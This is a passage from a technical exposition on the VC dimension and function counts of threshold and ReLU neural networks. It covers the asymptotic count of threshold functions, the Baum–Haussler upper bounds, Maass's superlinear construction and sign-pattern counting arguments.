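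We can restate the property in terms of random vectors. Write each corner with entries of −1 and 1, and add one more entry for the threshold. The question is then whether the span of n random sign vectors in n + 1 dimensions, meaning the set of all their weighted sums, contains any sign vector other than those n and their negatives. Zuev relied on a theorem of Andrew Odlyzko that handles somewhat fewer vectors than this. In 1995 Jeff Kahn, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi came within a constant number of vectors and obtained

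log₂T_n ≥ n² − n·log₂n − O(n),

where O(n) stands for an error of at most a constant times n. An error of that size in the logarithm still leaves T_n itself uncertain by a factor exponential in n.

### Xie's theorem

The gap closed in September, when Xie (2026), in *Boolean Threshold Functions, Neuron Capacity, and Memory Retrieval*, proved that

T_n = 2 · C(2^n − 1, n) · (1 + O(n^(−99))).

Any fixed exponent works in place of 99. The theorem follows from the result that the span of up to n − 1 random sign vectors in n dimensions almost always contains no sign vectors other than those vectors and their negatives. The limit of n − 1 cannot be raised, because n random sign vectors almost always span the whole space. The proof bounds the probability of an extra sign vector by roughly twice the probability that a certain common divisor of determinants is exponentially large, and then shows that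 such divisors are rare.

Irmatov (2020), in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, had claimed the same leading formula. Irmatov bounds T_n from below using the probability that a random square matrix of −1s and 1s is singular (has linearly dependent rows), and also claims that this probability is asymptotically equal to (n−1)²·2^(1−n). Xie reports that experts have found unresolved problems in the paper and does not see how its arguments give the formula for T_n. The formula turned out to be correct, but Xie lists the claim about singular matrices as open.

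Language models proved part of the new results. Xie links to two ChatGPT conversations. One gives a weaker form of the theorem, in which the error tends to zero but at no explicit rate. The other proves a conjecture of Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi about the probability that r random sign vectors are linearly dependent, for r up to n − 1. This probability is 2·C(r,2)·2^(−n) up to an exponentially smaller error, so it is essentially the chance that two of the vectors are equal or opposite.

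The theorem implies that the share eventually returns to 100 percent, but in the table of exact counts it falls to 1.2 percent at n = 9. Parallelograms explain much of this difference. For three random corners u, v and w, the point u + v − w completes a parallelogram, and it is also a corner with probability (3/4)^n. There are 3·C(n,3) ways to choose three of n random corners and decide which to subtract, so the expected number of completions that are corners is 3·C(n,3)·(3/4)^n. This number is about 19 at n = 9 and first drops below 1 at n = 35. The constant in Xie's error term is unspecified, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for the small cubes in the table.

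### About n² bits, but a VC dimension of n + 1

Taking logarithms in Xie's theorem gives

log₂T_n = n² − log₂(n!) + 1 + O(n^(−99)).

Naming the n corners that a hyperplane passes through takes n bits per corner. Their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(n!) bits, and one more bit specifies which side gets the 1s. For 784 inputs, the total is about 608,244 bits. The VC dimension is 785, and restricting the inputs to the cube doesn't lower it, since the n + 1 points in the proof above are all corners.

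The log-count is much larger than the VC dimension because it depends on how finely the whole domain divides weight space, while shattering involves only n + 1 points at a time. The *specification number* of a threshold function is the smallest number of labelled corners that rule out every other threshold function. It equals the number of walls around the function's region in weight space, where each wall corresponds to a corner whose label could change while all the others stay the same. Anthony shows that every function needs at least n + 1 labelled corners and that the average is at most 2n. Xie proves that the average approaches 2n. So about 2n well-chosen examples identify a typical function out of roughly 2^(n²), which is possible because the choice of each corner carries n bits. Some functions need far more. The function that is 0 everywhere needs all 2^n corners, because changing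 any single label gives another threshold function.

A learner that receives random examples has no such help, and its guarantee depends on which count we use. The table below compares two bounds on how many examples are enough to bring every function's training error within ε = 0.1 of its true error, with probability at least 95 percent. The first limits the probability of failure with m examples to 2|H|e^(−2ε²m), where |H| is the number of functions. The second uses Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound, 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8), where Π is Cover's count.

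| Inputs, n | VC dimension | Log-count, bits | Examples, from number of functions | Examples, from growth function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 305 | 10,800 | 166,000 |
| 100 | 101 | 9,476 | 329,000 | 862,000 |
| 784 | 785 | 608,244 | 21.1 million | 6.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 99.9 million | 3.46 billion | 86 million |

The first method requires a number of examples that grows like n², while the second requires roughly 8,600 examples per input. For small units the first method requires fewer examples, because the constants in its exponent are sixteen times better. The two methods require the same number at about 255 inputs, and a theorem with better constants than Vapnik and Chervonenkis's would lower that crossing point.

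The comparison also depends on the inputs. If each of the 784 pixels has 256 grey levels instead of two, there are 256^784 possible images. The bound on the log-count then rises about eightfold, and the number of examples obtained from it rises to about 170 million. The bound from the growth function stays at 6.7 million, even for real-valued pixels, because the growth function does not depend on how many images are possible.

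## Upper bounds for a whole threshold network

Cover's theorem counts the labellings that a single unit can produce on a fixed set of input points. In a network, a unit may receive the outputs of other units, so the points it has to label can change when the earlier weights change. Baum and Haussler deal with this by choosing labels for one unit at a time. This gives an upper bound on the growth function of any threshold network, and therefore on its VC dimension.

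### Labelling the examples one unit at a time

Because the connections form no loops, the units can be numbered so that each takes its inputs only from the network's inputs and from lower-numbered units. Anthony and Bartlett call the absence of loops the feed-forward condition in *The VC-Dimension of Linear Threshold Networks* (2010), a chapter of their book.

Now take any m examples. Unit 1 sees only the network's inputs, so it can label the examples in at most Π₁(m) ways, where Π₁ is its own growth function. Choose one of these labellings. Unit 2 may receive the output of unit 1, but we now know that output on every example, so unit 2 also has m fixed points to label. It can do so in at most Π₂(m) ways. A different choice for unit 1 would give unit 2 different points, but Π₂(m) is a limit for every set of m points. Continuing up to the output unit gives

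Π(m) ≤ Π₁(m) · Π₂(m) · … · Π_N(m).

A threshold unit i with w_i weights, counting its threshold, has VC dimension w_i, and the w_i add up to W. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives Π_i(m) ≤ (em/w_i)^(w_i) for m ≥ w_i, and Π(m) is at most the product of these bounds over all units.

This product still depends on how the weights are divided among the units. An inequality about entropy removes that dependence. The shares a_i = w_i/W add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over N units, and the entropy of such a distribution is at most log₂N:

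a₁log₂(1/a₁) + … + a_N log₂(1/a_N) ≤ log₂N.

Multiplying by W and taking powers of 2 shows that the product of all the terms (W/w_i)^(w_i) is at most N^W. Since em/w_i equals em/W times W/w_i, we get, for m ≥ W,

Π(m) ≤ (em/W)^W · N^W = (Nem/W)^W.

The entropy is largest when all units have equally many weights, and in that case this last step loses nothing.

### From the count to the VC dimension

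If (Nem/W)^W is less than 2^m for some m, the network cannot shatter m points, so its VC dimension is below that m. Baum and Haussler try m = 2W log₂(eN). The left side becomes (2eN log₂(eN))^W and the right side becomes (eN)^(2W), so the inequality holds if 2log₂(eN) is less than eN. This is true for every N ≥ 2, and therefore

VC dimension ≤ 2W log₂(eN).

For N = 1 this choice of m just fails, but then the VC dimension is exactly W.

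The 784-100-1 network has W = 78,601 and N = 101. Log₂(101e) is about 8.10, so the bound is about 1.27 million points, or 16 per weight. The formula is simple but somewhat inaccurate, and the table shows how much smaller the bound becomes when we calculate more carefully with the same argument.

| Method for the 784-100-1 network | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|
| 2W log₂(eN) | 1,273,500 |
| Solving (Nem/W)^W = 2^m numerically | 915,100 |
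| Using Cover's exact count for every unit | 912,500 |
| Also merging equivalent hidden layers | 911,800 |

The last row corrects for double counting. Reordering the 100 hidden units along with their output weights doesn't change the network's output. Swapping the 0s and 1s of a hidden unit doesn't change it either, if the output unit's weight and threshold are adjusted to compensate. Nearly every hidden layer therefore has 100! · 2^100, or about 2^625, equivalent versions. Correcting for them subtracts only about 625 from the exponent of a count of roughly 2^912,000.

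### Where the count is loose

The product counts the ways of labelling the examples at *every* unit, although only the output unit's labels matter. For the small exclusive-or network (N = 3, W = 9), the product on the four corners of a square is 14³ = 2,744, but four points have only 16 labellings. For example, if the output unit gives both hidden units zero weight, all 196 combinations of hidden labellings produce the same output labels.

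Shawe-Taylor and Anthony (1991) use this excess in *Sample sizes for multiple-output threshold networks*. They prove that the product is an upper bound on the number of different patterns that all the units together can produce on m examples. The bound 2W log₂(eN) therefore holds for a network with any number of outputs, once the VC dimension is suitably extended to such networks. Extra output units raise the bound only by adding weights and units.

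The product also counts each unit's labellings as if the unit received m different inputs. In the exclusive-or network, the output unit receives two bits, so it has at most four different inputs and contributes a factor of at most 14, however many examples there are. The two hidden units are half-planes, each with at most m² − m + 2 labellings, so the whole network has at most 14(m² − m + 2)² labellings. This is less than 2^m at m = 22, so the VC dimension is at most 21, compared with the bound of 54 from the general formula.

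For larger networks, it is harder to know how much the product overcounts. Baum and Haussler did not know whether the logarithm in their bound was avoidable. Later lower bounds showed that it is unavoidable for some wirings.

### Why depth does not appear

The argument uses the ordering of the units and the number of weights at each one, but not the number of layers, so a deep network and a shallow one with the same W and N get the same bound. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) show in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of networks of piecewise-linear units can grow in proportion to the number of layers as well as the number of weights. For threshold units they give W log W as the right order, with no factor for depth, and credit the upper bound to Cover (1968) as well as to Baum and Haussler.

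That order is correct for the wirings with the largest VC dimension at a given W, but it can be far too high for others. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks*, point out that a threshold unit outputs only one bit, which severely limits what later layers can do. ("Heaviside" is another name for the threshold function.) Along any straight line through the input space, the network's output changes at most as many times as there are units in the first hidden layer. Later layers receive only the first layer's bits, so they cannot add a boundary where none of those bits changes.

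Consider a network with two inputs and hidden layers of ten units each. The ten lines of the first layer divide the plane into at most 56 regions, and the network's output is constant on each region. Once the first layer's labels are fixed, the m examples fall into at most 56 groups, so the later layers can label them in at most 2^56 ways. The whole network can therefore label the examples in at most (m² − m + 2)^10 · 2^56 ways. This is less than 2^m at m = 211, so the VC dimension is at most 210 for any number of layers.

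| Hidden layers of ten units | Weights, W | 2W log₂(eN) | Bound from regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 402 | 210 |
| 10 | 1,031 | 16,700 | 210 |
| 100 | 10,931 | 249,000 | 210 |

For n inputs and hidden layers of p units, the VC dimension is at most of order p^n at every depth. Kong and colleagues take this from a theorem in Wang and Scott's *VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime* (2021), which studies networks whose VC dimension can be much smaller than their number of weights. This bound no longer holds if the inputs also connect directly to at least one unit in every hidden layer. Kong and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of a sufficiently deep and wide network then grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, even though the added connections are comparatively few. Baum and Haussler's bound allows any wiring without loops,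 so it covers both kinds of network. This generality is one reason it can be so loose for networks without the added connections.

Counting regions does not help with the 784-100-1 network, because a hundred hyperplanes in 784 dimensions can produce all 2^100 combinations of hidden outputs, far more than the number of examples in any data set.

### Why the units need binary outputs

The argument moves from unit 1 to unit 2 by fixing unit 1's outputs on the m examples. Each output of a threshold unit is 0 or 1, so there are finitely many ways to fix them. If unit 1 instead passed on its weighted sum, or a smooth function of it, almost any change in its weights, however small, would give unit 2 a new set of points, and the first factor in the product would be infinite. Grouping the weight settings that give the same signs at unit 1 would not help, because settings in the same group would still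 send different numbers to unit 2.

The argument requires only that each unit have a binary output. Baum and Haussler state their theorem for any units with binary outputs, replacing W with the sum of the units' VC dimensions, so it also covers units whose boundaries are spheres or other curved surfaces. They conjectured that similar bounds hold for units with continuous outputs. Proofs for those units require a different counting method, based on the sign patterns of polynomials in the weights.

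### Networks with few non-zero weights

Some training methods are designed to set as many weights as possible to zero. If we knew in advance which connections would keep nonzero weights, we could delete the others and apply the bound to the smaller network. Usually the remaining connections depend on the data, so the count of labellings has to cover every possible choice of them.

Suppose the full network has N′ units and E′ connections, with E′ ≥ N′. At most E connections keep non-zero weights, and at most N units still receive any input through them. Let W = E + N. There are at most (N′)^N · (E′)^E ways to choose the surviving units and connections, which is no more than (E′)^W. Each choice leaves a network with at most (Nem/W)^W labellings, so the total is at most

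(NE′em/W)^W.

This is the earlier count with NE′ in place of N, so the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eNE′). The bound depends on the size of the full network only through the logarithm of E′.

Suppose that the 784-100-1 network keeps only 1,000 of its 78,500 connections and still uses all 101 units, so that W = 1,101. If the remaining connections are fixed in advance, the bound is about 17,800. If the learner may choose them, it rises to about 53,600, still less than a twentieth of the bound for the full network. Baum and Haussler call their count of the choices crude. Solving for m directly lowers the first bound to about 12,800. Doing the same for the second, and using the actual number of ways to choose 1,000 connections out of 78,500, about 2^7,722, lowers it to about 21,400. These bounds require the weights of the removed connections to be exactly zero, because a tiny nonzero weight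 adds as much to W as a large one.

The logarithmic factor can be necessary even for a single unit. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, consider a unit with n inputs, a threshold of zero and at most s non-zero weights. Its VC dimension is s if the s inputs are fixed, but lies between s·log₂(2n/s) and 2s·log₂(en/s) if the learner chooses them.

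We illustrate the construction behind the lower bound with n = 784 and s = 49. We divide the inputs into 49 blocks of 16 and give each block five points that are 0 on all other blocks. Across these five points, each of the block's 16 inputs follows a different one of the 16 patterns of 1s and −1s that start with 1. If we write the label 0 as −1, every labelling of the five points is either one of these patterns or the opposite of one. A weight of 1 or −1 on the matching input, with zeros on the rest of the block, then produces the labelling. Doing this in every block shatters 245 points with 49 non-zero weights, five times as many points as with fixed inputs. The upper bound is 533.

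### Counting the functions on the cube

The log-count also extends from single units to whole networks. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, estimate it for layered networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Every unit connects to all units in the next layer and to no others. If the layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, counting the inputs as the first layer, then up to constant factors

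log₂|H| ≈ Σ min(n₁, …, n_k) · n_k · n_(k+1),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. The sum itself is an upper bound if every layer before the output has at least four units. For the lower bound, the authors multiply it by a constant that does not depend on the depth or the layer sizes, and they require that no layer be much smaller than the logarithm of a later layer's size.

The 784-100-1 network satisfies these conditions. The hidden layer contributes 784 · 784 · 100 = 61,465,600 bits, and the output unit adds 100 · 100 · 1 = 10,000, for a total of 61,475,600. Xie's formula for single units lowers this to about 60.8 million.

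Adding the units' log-counts repeats the product argument, with all 2^784 possible inputs in place of the m examples. As before, it could overcount because different hidden layers may lead to the same output. Baldi and Vershynin use a method they call multiplexing to prove that the excess is small for one hidden layer. With 100 hidden units, seven of the 784 inputs serve as a selector, which is enough because 2^7 = 128. Each hidden unit has its own selector code. It computes a threshold function of the other 777 inputs when its code appears, and outputs 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit can do both if the selector's weights are large enough. The output unit computes "or".

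We can read off all 100 hidden functions from the network's output by setting the selector to each code in turn. Different choices of these functions therefore give different networks, and the log-count is at least 100 times that of a unit with 777 inputs. If we ignore the error term in Xie's formula, this lower bound is about 59.7 million bits, within 2 percent of the upper bound.

So the product is nearly exact on the whole cube, but it may still be inaccurate on a million examples. The VC dimension depends on the smaller samples, where the growth function falls below 2^m, and multiplexing gives little direct information about those. The Sauer–Shelah lemma does connect the number of functions on the cube to the VC dimension. The network could not compute 2^(59.7 million) different functions on the cube if its VC dimension were below about 77,700. The best upper bound in the table is more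 than ten times this lower bound.

Baldi and Vershynin interpret the log-count as a limit on how much information training can store in the network, which the VC dimension does not measure. Two weight settings that compute the same function give the same outputs, so extra digits in the weights that don't change the function store no more information. For the 784-100-1 network, the limit averages about 775 bits per connection.

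### What narrow layers do

The factor min(n₁, …, n_k) in the formula comes from the narrowest layer up to layer k. If one of these layers has only q units, it can produce at most 2^q different signals, and two inputs that produce the same signal there also produce the same output in every later layer. A later unit with r inputs therefore has at most 2^q different points to label, so its log-count is at most about rq. If all 2^r points were possible, its log-count would be about r².

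Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them. If the network has 784 inputs and no earlier layer is narrower than that, these connections contribute up to 784 million bits. If an earlier layer has 100 units, they contribute at most 100 million. In Baum and Haussler's bound, each connection counts the same in both cases.

The extreme case is a hidden layer with a single unit. The layers after it receive only one bit, which they can copy, reverse or ignore. Adding more of these layers creates no new functions, so the VC dimension stays the same, but the bound 2W log₂(eN) increases.

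For a fixed number of units in equally wide layers, adding depth also reduces the log-count. Dividing M units, including the inputs, into L equal layers gives a log-count of order M³/L², because narrower layers have fewer connections and each connection contributes fewer bits. If the number of connections is fixed instead, and no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the log-count is of order n₁ times the number of connections at any depth.

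## Lower bounds: how many points a threshold network can shatter

The counting argument shows that the 784-100-1 network cannot shatter more than about 912,000 points, nearly 12 per weight. To show that the network can shatter some smaller number of points, we need a set of that many points and, for every labelling of the set, weights that produce that labelling.

### Slicing with parallel hyperplanes

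Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, gave a construction that uses hidden units in pairs. If a set of points in n dimensions is in general position, a hyperplane through any n of them contains no others. Two parallel copies of this hyperplane, shifted slightly to either side, therefore enclose only those n points. One hidden unit outputs 1 above the lower copy, and the other outputs 1 above the upper copy. If the output unit gives them weights +1 and −1, their contributions add up to 1 between the copies, cancel above both, and are both 0 below.

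If k is even, k hidden units make k/2 slices, which can hold kn/2 points. That is enough to shatter a set of kn points. If at most half of the points have label 1, the slices contain those points. Otherwise, the slices contain the points with label 0, and the output unit reverses its answer. A slice can contain fewer than n points, because its hyperplane can tilt to avoid the rest of the set.

In the smallest interesting case, a network with two inputs and two hidden units shatters any four points in the plane, provided no three lie on a line. For the exclusive-or labelling of a square's corners, the slice runs along the diagonal through (1,0) and (0,1). Its two edges are the boundaries of an "or" unit and an "and" unit, so this is the three-unit network from the beginning. With four hidden units and eight points, any four points labelled 1 can be split into two pairs, with one slice for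 each pair.

Earlier constructions needed m − 1 hidden units to shatter m points, while slicing needs only about m/n. By slicing, the 784-100-1 network can shatter 78,400 points, nearly one for each of its 78,601 weights.

The corners of a cube are not in general position, so binary inputs need a different argument. Baum and Haussler proved that, when n is large, k hidden units can almost always shatter a random set of about kn/2 corners. They divide the set into groups in advance and give each group its own slice, so a pair of units handles about n points instead of 2n. Each group has n(1 − 10/ln n) points, which is positive only when n exceeds about 22,000.

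Anthony and Bartlett give a simpler construction that shatters nk + 1 corners, with one hyperplane for each hidden unit. In a three-dimensional example with two hidden units, the first unit's boundary passes through 100, 010 and 001, the neighbours of 000, and the second unit's boundary passes through the three neighbours of 111. Each unit outputs 0 at the corner it cuts off, and the output unit computes "and". Moving either plane very slightly can give its three corners any labels without affecting the other three, so the network shatters these six corners.

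In all these labellings 000 has label 0. To give it label 1, we reverse both hidden units and replace "and" by "or". The other six corners can still have any labels, so the network shatters seven corners with 11 weights. In general, the construction needs k corners, any two of which differ in at least three coordinates. With 784 inputs, far more than 100 such corners exist, so the 784-100-1 network shatters 78,401 binary inputs.

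Neither construction covers networks with missing connections. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, Bartlett (1993) proved that with real inputs the VC dimension is at least proportional to W for any network with one hidden layer, however it is wired, and for some fully connected networks with two hidden layers.

### A conjecture about the number of weights

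These results suggested that the VC dimension is at most proportional to W and that the logarithm in the upper bound 2W log₂(eN) comes only from the method of proof. The VC dimensions of the individual units add up to W, and it was hard to see how a network could shatter many more than W points.

Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, disproved the conjecture. He constructed networks with two hidden layers whose VC dimension grows like W log W, even with binary inputs. His earlier version needed three hidden layers.

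The gap between a single unit's log-count and its VC dimension suggests why this is possible. The unit's weights can store much more information than the unit can turn into labels by itself, and other units in Maass's networks extract more of that information.

### How one weight can store several labels

In Maass's construction, n is a power of 2 that sets the size of the network. The network has 2n + log₂n binary inputs, split into three blocks of lengths n, n and log₂n. Each example has exactly one 1 in each block, at positions p, q and b, so it is a string of three unit vectors, e_p e_q e_b (Maass writes m for b). The network shatters the set of all n² log₂n such examples.

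To see how, fix any labelling. For each pair p and q, the labels for b = 1, 2, …, log₂n form a word of log₂n bits. We can write the word for p and q in row p and column q of an n × n table. There are n possible words. Suppose for now that each word appears once in every column, so that each column is a permutation of the n words.

The network stores this table in reverse. For each word and column, it has a weight equal to the number of the row where the word appears in that column. These weights are whole numbers from 1 to n, so each holds log₂n bits.

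For each word, two threshold units in the first hidden layer test whether the word is in row p of column q. Both units give the first block's inputs the fixed weights 1, 2, …, n, which sum to p on that block. The second block has a single 1, at position q, so it selects the word's stored row number for column q. One unit outputs 1 if p is at least the stored number, and the other outputs 1 if p is at most the stored number. Both units output 1 for the word in row p, and exactly one does for every other word.

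For example, take n = 4 and a column with the words 10, 00, 11 and 01 in rows 1 to 4. The table shows the outputs for p = 3.

| Word | Stored row | Is 3 at least the stored row? | Is 3 at most the stored row? | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To read the first bit of the word in row 3, a unit in the second hidden layer adds the outputs for all words that start with 1, which are 10 and 11. The total is 1 + 2 = 3. For p = 2, where the word is 00, the total is 2. In general, half of the n words have a 1 at position b, so the total is n/2 + 1 if the bit is 1 and n/2 if it is 0, and a single threshold can separate the two. The second hidden layer has separate units for each position b, which respond only if input b in the third block is 1, and the output unit computes the "or" of these units.

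Most labellings repeat some words within a column. For instance, if every label is 0, the word 00 fills the whole table. Maass therefore writes each word as the bitwise exclusive-or of two others, chosen so that neither of the two new columns repeats a word.

We can choose the two new columns row by row. After ℓ rows, the next word in the first column and the matching word in the second must each differ from the ℓ words above it in its own column. This excludes at most 2ℓ of the n choices, so at least one remains when ℓ < n/2. The method therefore works for half the rows, and a second pair of columns handles the other half. We can fill the unused half of each new column in any order that makes the column a permutation. Maass credits the underlying circuit methods to Neciporuk (1964) and Lupanov (1972).

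An exclusive-or can equal 1 in two ways. The table has two halves, so each position b has four cases, and the second hidden layer needs 4 log₂n units.

### What the construction costs

Four stored tables, with n words each and two units per word, require 8n units in the first hidden layer. Each has 2n connections to the inputs, which makes 16n² connections. Including the smaller parts of the network, the exact number is

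16n² + (8 log₂n + 2)n + 16 log₂n.

The network shatters n² log₂n points, or about log₂n/16 points per connection. This ratio grows without limit, which disproves the conjecture, but it grows slowly. At n = 1,024 the network has 16.9 million connections and shatters 10.5 million points. The points first outnumber the connections at n = 2^17, with about 292 billion points and 275 billion connections.

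Only 8n² of the connection weights depend on the labelling. If we fixed all the other weights in advance, the points would outnumber the adjustable weights once n reached 512.

The construction's weights are all whole numbers of O(log n) bits, so it doesn't rely on extreme precision as the one-parameter sine class does. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir show in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* that a network with continuous units can extract the bits of a weight one after another.

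Maass also proved the W log W rate for ordinary fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers. The total number of units and the width of the first hidden layer must both be proportional to the number of inputs, n, but the second hidden layer needs only about 4 log n units. Setting the unneeded weights to 0 turns such a network into a smaller copy of the special network.

The copy can be much smaller. In a network with 784 inputs, 784 units in the first hidden layer and 40 in the second, the largest copy that fits has n = 64 and shatters 24,576 points. If the inputs are real, slicing with the same first hidden layer gives a shattered set of 614,656 points, 25 times as many.

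### One hidden layer is enough for real inputs

Maass's theorem requires two hidden layers, so it doesn't apply to the 784-100-1 network. In 1993 Akito Sakurai proved that one hidden layer is enough for the W log W rate if the inputs are real numbers. His *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* later gave a lower bound of roughly ½W log₂k and an upper bound of roughly W log₂k, where k is the number of hidden units. Maass's *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets* credits Sakurai with finding the exact constant for real inputs, but the bounds in Sakurai's own summary differ by a factor of two. For the 784-100-1 network, ½W log₂k is about 261,000, which is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

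Maass listed the case of one hidden layer and *binary* inputs as an open problem. For this case, the constructions above give a VC dimension proportional to W, without the logarithmic factor.

When the output unit can compute only "and" or "or", a network with k hidden units computes an intersection or union of k half-spaces. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that the VC dimension of these classes in n dimensions is at most of order nk log k, and asked whether this was the right order.

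The VC dimension of unions of k half-planes is exactly 2k + 1. If 2k + 1 points lie on a circle, any subset of them forms at most k unbroken runs, and one half-plane can cut off each run, so the VC dimension is at least 2k + 1. Dobkin and Gunopulos proved that in three dimensions it is at most 4k. Many researchers expected it to be of order nk in higher dimensions n too, and some published results relied on this.

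Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) proved in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* that the logarithm is necessary in every dimension from four upwards. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019 as *Tight Lower Bounds on the VC-dimension of Geometric Set Systems*. The proof starts from an earlier result by Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach, who showed that in n/2 dimensions there is a collection of order nk log k boxes such that, for any subset of them, we can place at most k points that hit every box in the subset and none of the others.

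The rest of the proof turns boxes into points and points into half-spaces:

1. A box with sides from x_i to x_i′ becomes a point in n dimensions with coordinates x₁, 1/x₁′, x₂, 1/x₂′ and so on. A point q lies in the box exactly when x_i ≤ q_i and 1/x_i′ ≤ 1/q_i for every i. So q becomes a new box that has one corner at the origin and contains exactly the points that came from boxes hit by q.
2. Call the side lengths of the new box b₁, …, b_n. We stretch the coordinates so that consecutive values on each axis differ by a factor of more than n. The half-space x₁/b₁ + … + x_n/b_n ≤ n then contains the same points of the set as the box does. For a point in the box, each term is at most 1, and for a point outside it, some term is greater than n.

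Each of the k hitting points thus gives one half-space, and the union of these half-spaces contains exactly the chosen points. Exchanging 0s and 1s gives the same result for intersections.

This construction shatters more points than slicing even at modest sizes. For n = 784 and k = 64, the paper's formula gives 56,448 points, more than the 50,305 weights in the 784-64-1 network.

We can extend the construction to the 784-100-1 network by adding a second copy with k = 32, reflected and placed far away. All the half-spaces in the original copy face the same way, towards the origin, and neither copy's half-spaces reach the other's points. The second copy adds 25,088 points, so the 96 half-spaces together shatter 81,536 points. The remaining four hidden units can output 0. The VC dimension of the network with real inputs is therefore at least 81,536, which is more than its number of weights,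 78,601, and at most about 911,800.

In *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions*, Anthony (2026) applies the theorem outside neural networks, to rules that give each input the label of the closest of r stored examples. Such a rule can represent an intersection of half-spaces by storing a point inside it with label 1 and that point's mirror image in each boundary with label 0. An input is closer to the inner point than to any of the mirror images exactly when it lies in the intersection. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore of order nr log r when n is at least 4 and r is at least 3.

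### What "tight" means

The upper bound 2W log₂(eN) holds for every threshold network, and it is asymptotically tight because there are arbitrarily large networks whose VC dimension is at least some fixed fraction of it. So no bound that grows more slowly than W log W can hold for all threshold networks.

The fixed fraction can be small. Maass's network with n = 2^17 shatters 292 billion points, while the upper bound is about 11.8 trillion, 40 times as many. In Anthony and Bartlett's version of the theorem, for every W above 32, some network with two hidden layers, N units and at most W weights has a VC dimension of at least (1/132)W log₂(N/16). This guarantees more points than weights only if N is greater than 2^136. The theorem is correct about growth rates, but this constant makes it useless for networks of any practical size, where the bound from half-spaces is much more informative.

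The VC dimension also depends on the largest set of points a network can shatter, which may be unusual. Kowalczyk showed that, with positive probability, a network with n inputs and k units in its first hidden layer can produce only as many labellings of a random set as a single unit with nk inputs. On such a set, the network can produce half of all labellings when there are about two points per weight, which is about 157,000 points for the 784-100-1 network. A large network can thus shatter a carefully chosen set of order W log W points but fail to produce most labellings of some random sets of the same size.

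A particular architecture may never reach the W log W rate. Extra depth can be wasted, as in the networks with two inputs and hidden layers of ten units. Extra width can be wasted too. If the first hidden layer has ten units, the second receives at most 1,024 patterns. Once the second has 1,024 units, one for each pattern, the network can compute every function of those ten bits. Further units in the second layer add weights but cannot increase the VC dimension. Anthony and Bartlett note that if the second layer is smaller than some fixed exponential function of the first layer's width, the VC dimension is at least proportional to W. They did not know whether this lower bound could be raised to order W log W without a stricter limit on the second layer.

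## Repeated units and continuous units

The W log W rate applies to networks in which each unit outputs a single bit and has its own weights. In most modern networks the units output real numbers, and many networks reuse weights. Either change can raise the VC dimension to the order of W².

### Counting sign patterns

Baum and Haussler's unit-by-unit count fails for real-valued outputs, because these can take infinitely many values. Instead, one can keep the examples fixed and treat the weights as variables.

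The most common continuous unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* illustrates the method with a network that has one input x, two ReLU hidden units with input weights w₁ and w₂, and an output unit with weights w₃ and w₄. If both hidden sums are positive, the output is w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x. If only the first is positive, the output is w₃w₁x, if only the second is, it is w₄w₂x, and if neither is, it is 0. The label is 1 when the output is positive, so it depends only on the signs of five polynomials: w₁x, w₂x, w₃w₁x, w₄w₂x and w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x.

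With m examples there are 5m polynomials in the four weights, and the network has at most as many labellings as these polynomials have sign patterns. Each polynomial is zero on a surface in weight space, and the surfaces cut the space into regions, just as hyperplanes do for a single threshold unit. Hugh Warren bounded the number of regions in 1968. In a slightly improved form, his result says that m polynomials of degree at most D in k variables, with k ≤ m, have at most

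2(2emD/k)^k

sign patterns. For a single threshold unit, where D = 1, this is 2^(k+1) times the Sauer–Shelah bound of (em/k)^k, or about one extra bit per weight.

In 1995 Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum turned this count into a general theorem. If a class has k parameters, and every label depends only on the signs of s polynomials of degree at most D in the parameters and inputs, then its VC dimension is at most 2k log₂(8eDs). For the small ReLU network, k = 4, s = 5 and D = 3, so the bound is 66. The true value is 2, because all positive inputs get the same label and so do all negative ones. The theorem is more useful for large classes, since s appears only inside a logarithm. It does not cover the sine class, because sin(ax) changes sign infinitely often as a varies, while a polynomial in one variable has no more zeros than its degree.

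### Why depth matters for ReLU networks

For deeper networks, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian divide weight space one layer at a time. On a fixed example, the sum that enters a first-layer unit is a polynomial of degree 1 in that layer's weights. Warren's bound limits the number of regions in which none of these sums changes sign on any of the m examples. Within a region, each first-layer unit stays either on or off for each example, so it outputs either its sum or 0. The sums that enter the second layer are then polynomials of degree 2, since they multiply first-layer weights by second-layer weights. The signs of these sums divide each region into smaller ones, and the proof repeats this step for each later layer.

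In layer i, the degree is at most i. If k_i is the number of units in layer i and V_i is the number of weights in layers 1 to i together, multiplying the counts gives

Π(m) ≤ the product over all layers of 2(2em·i·k_i/V_i)^(V_i).

The exponents V₁, …, V_L add up to at most LW, so the VC dimension is O(WL log W).

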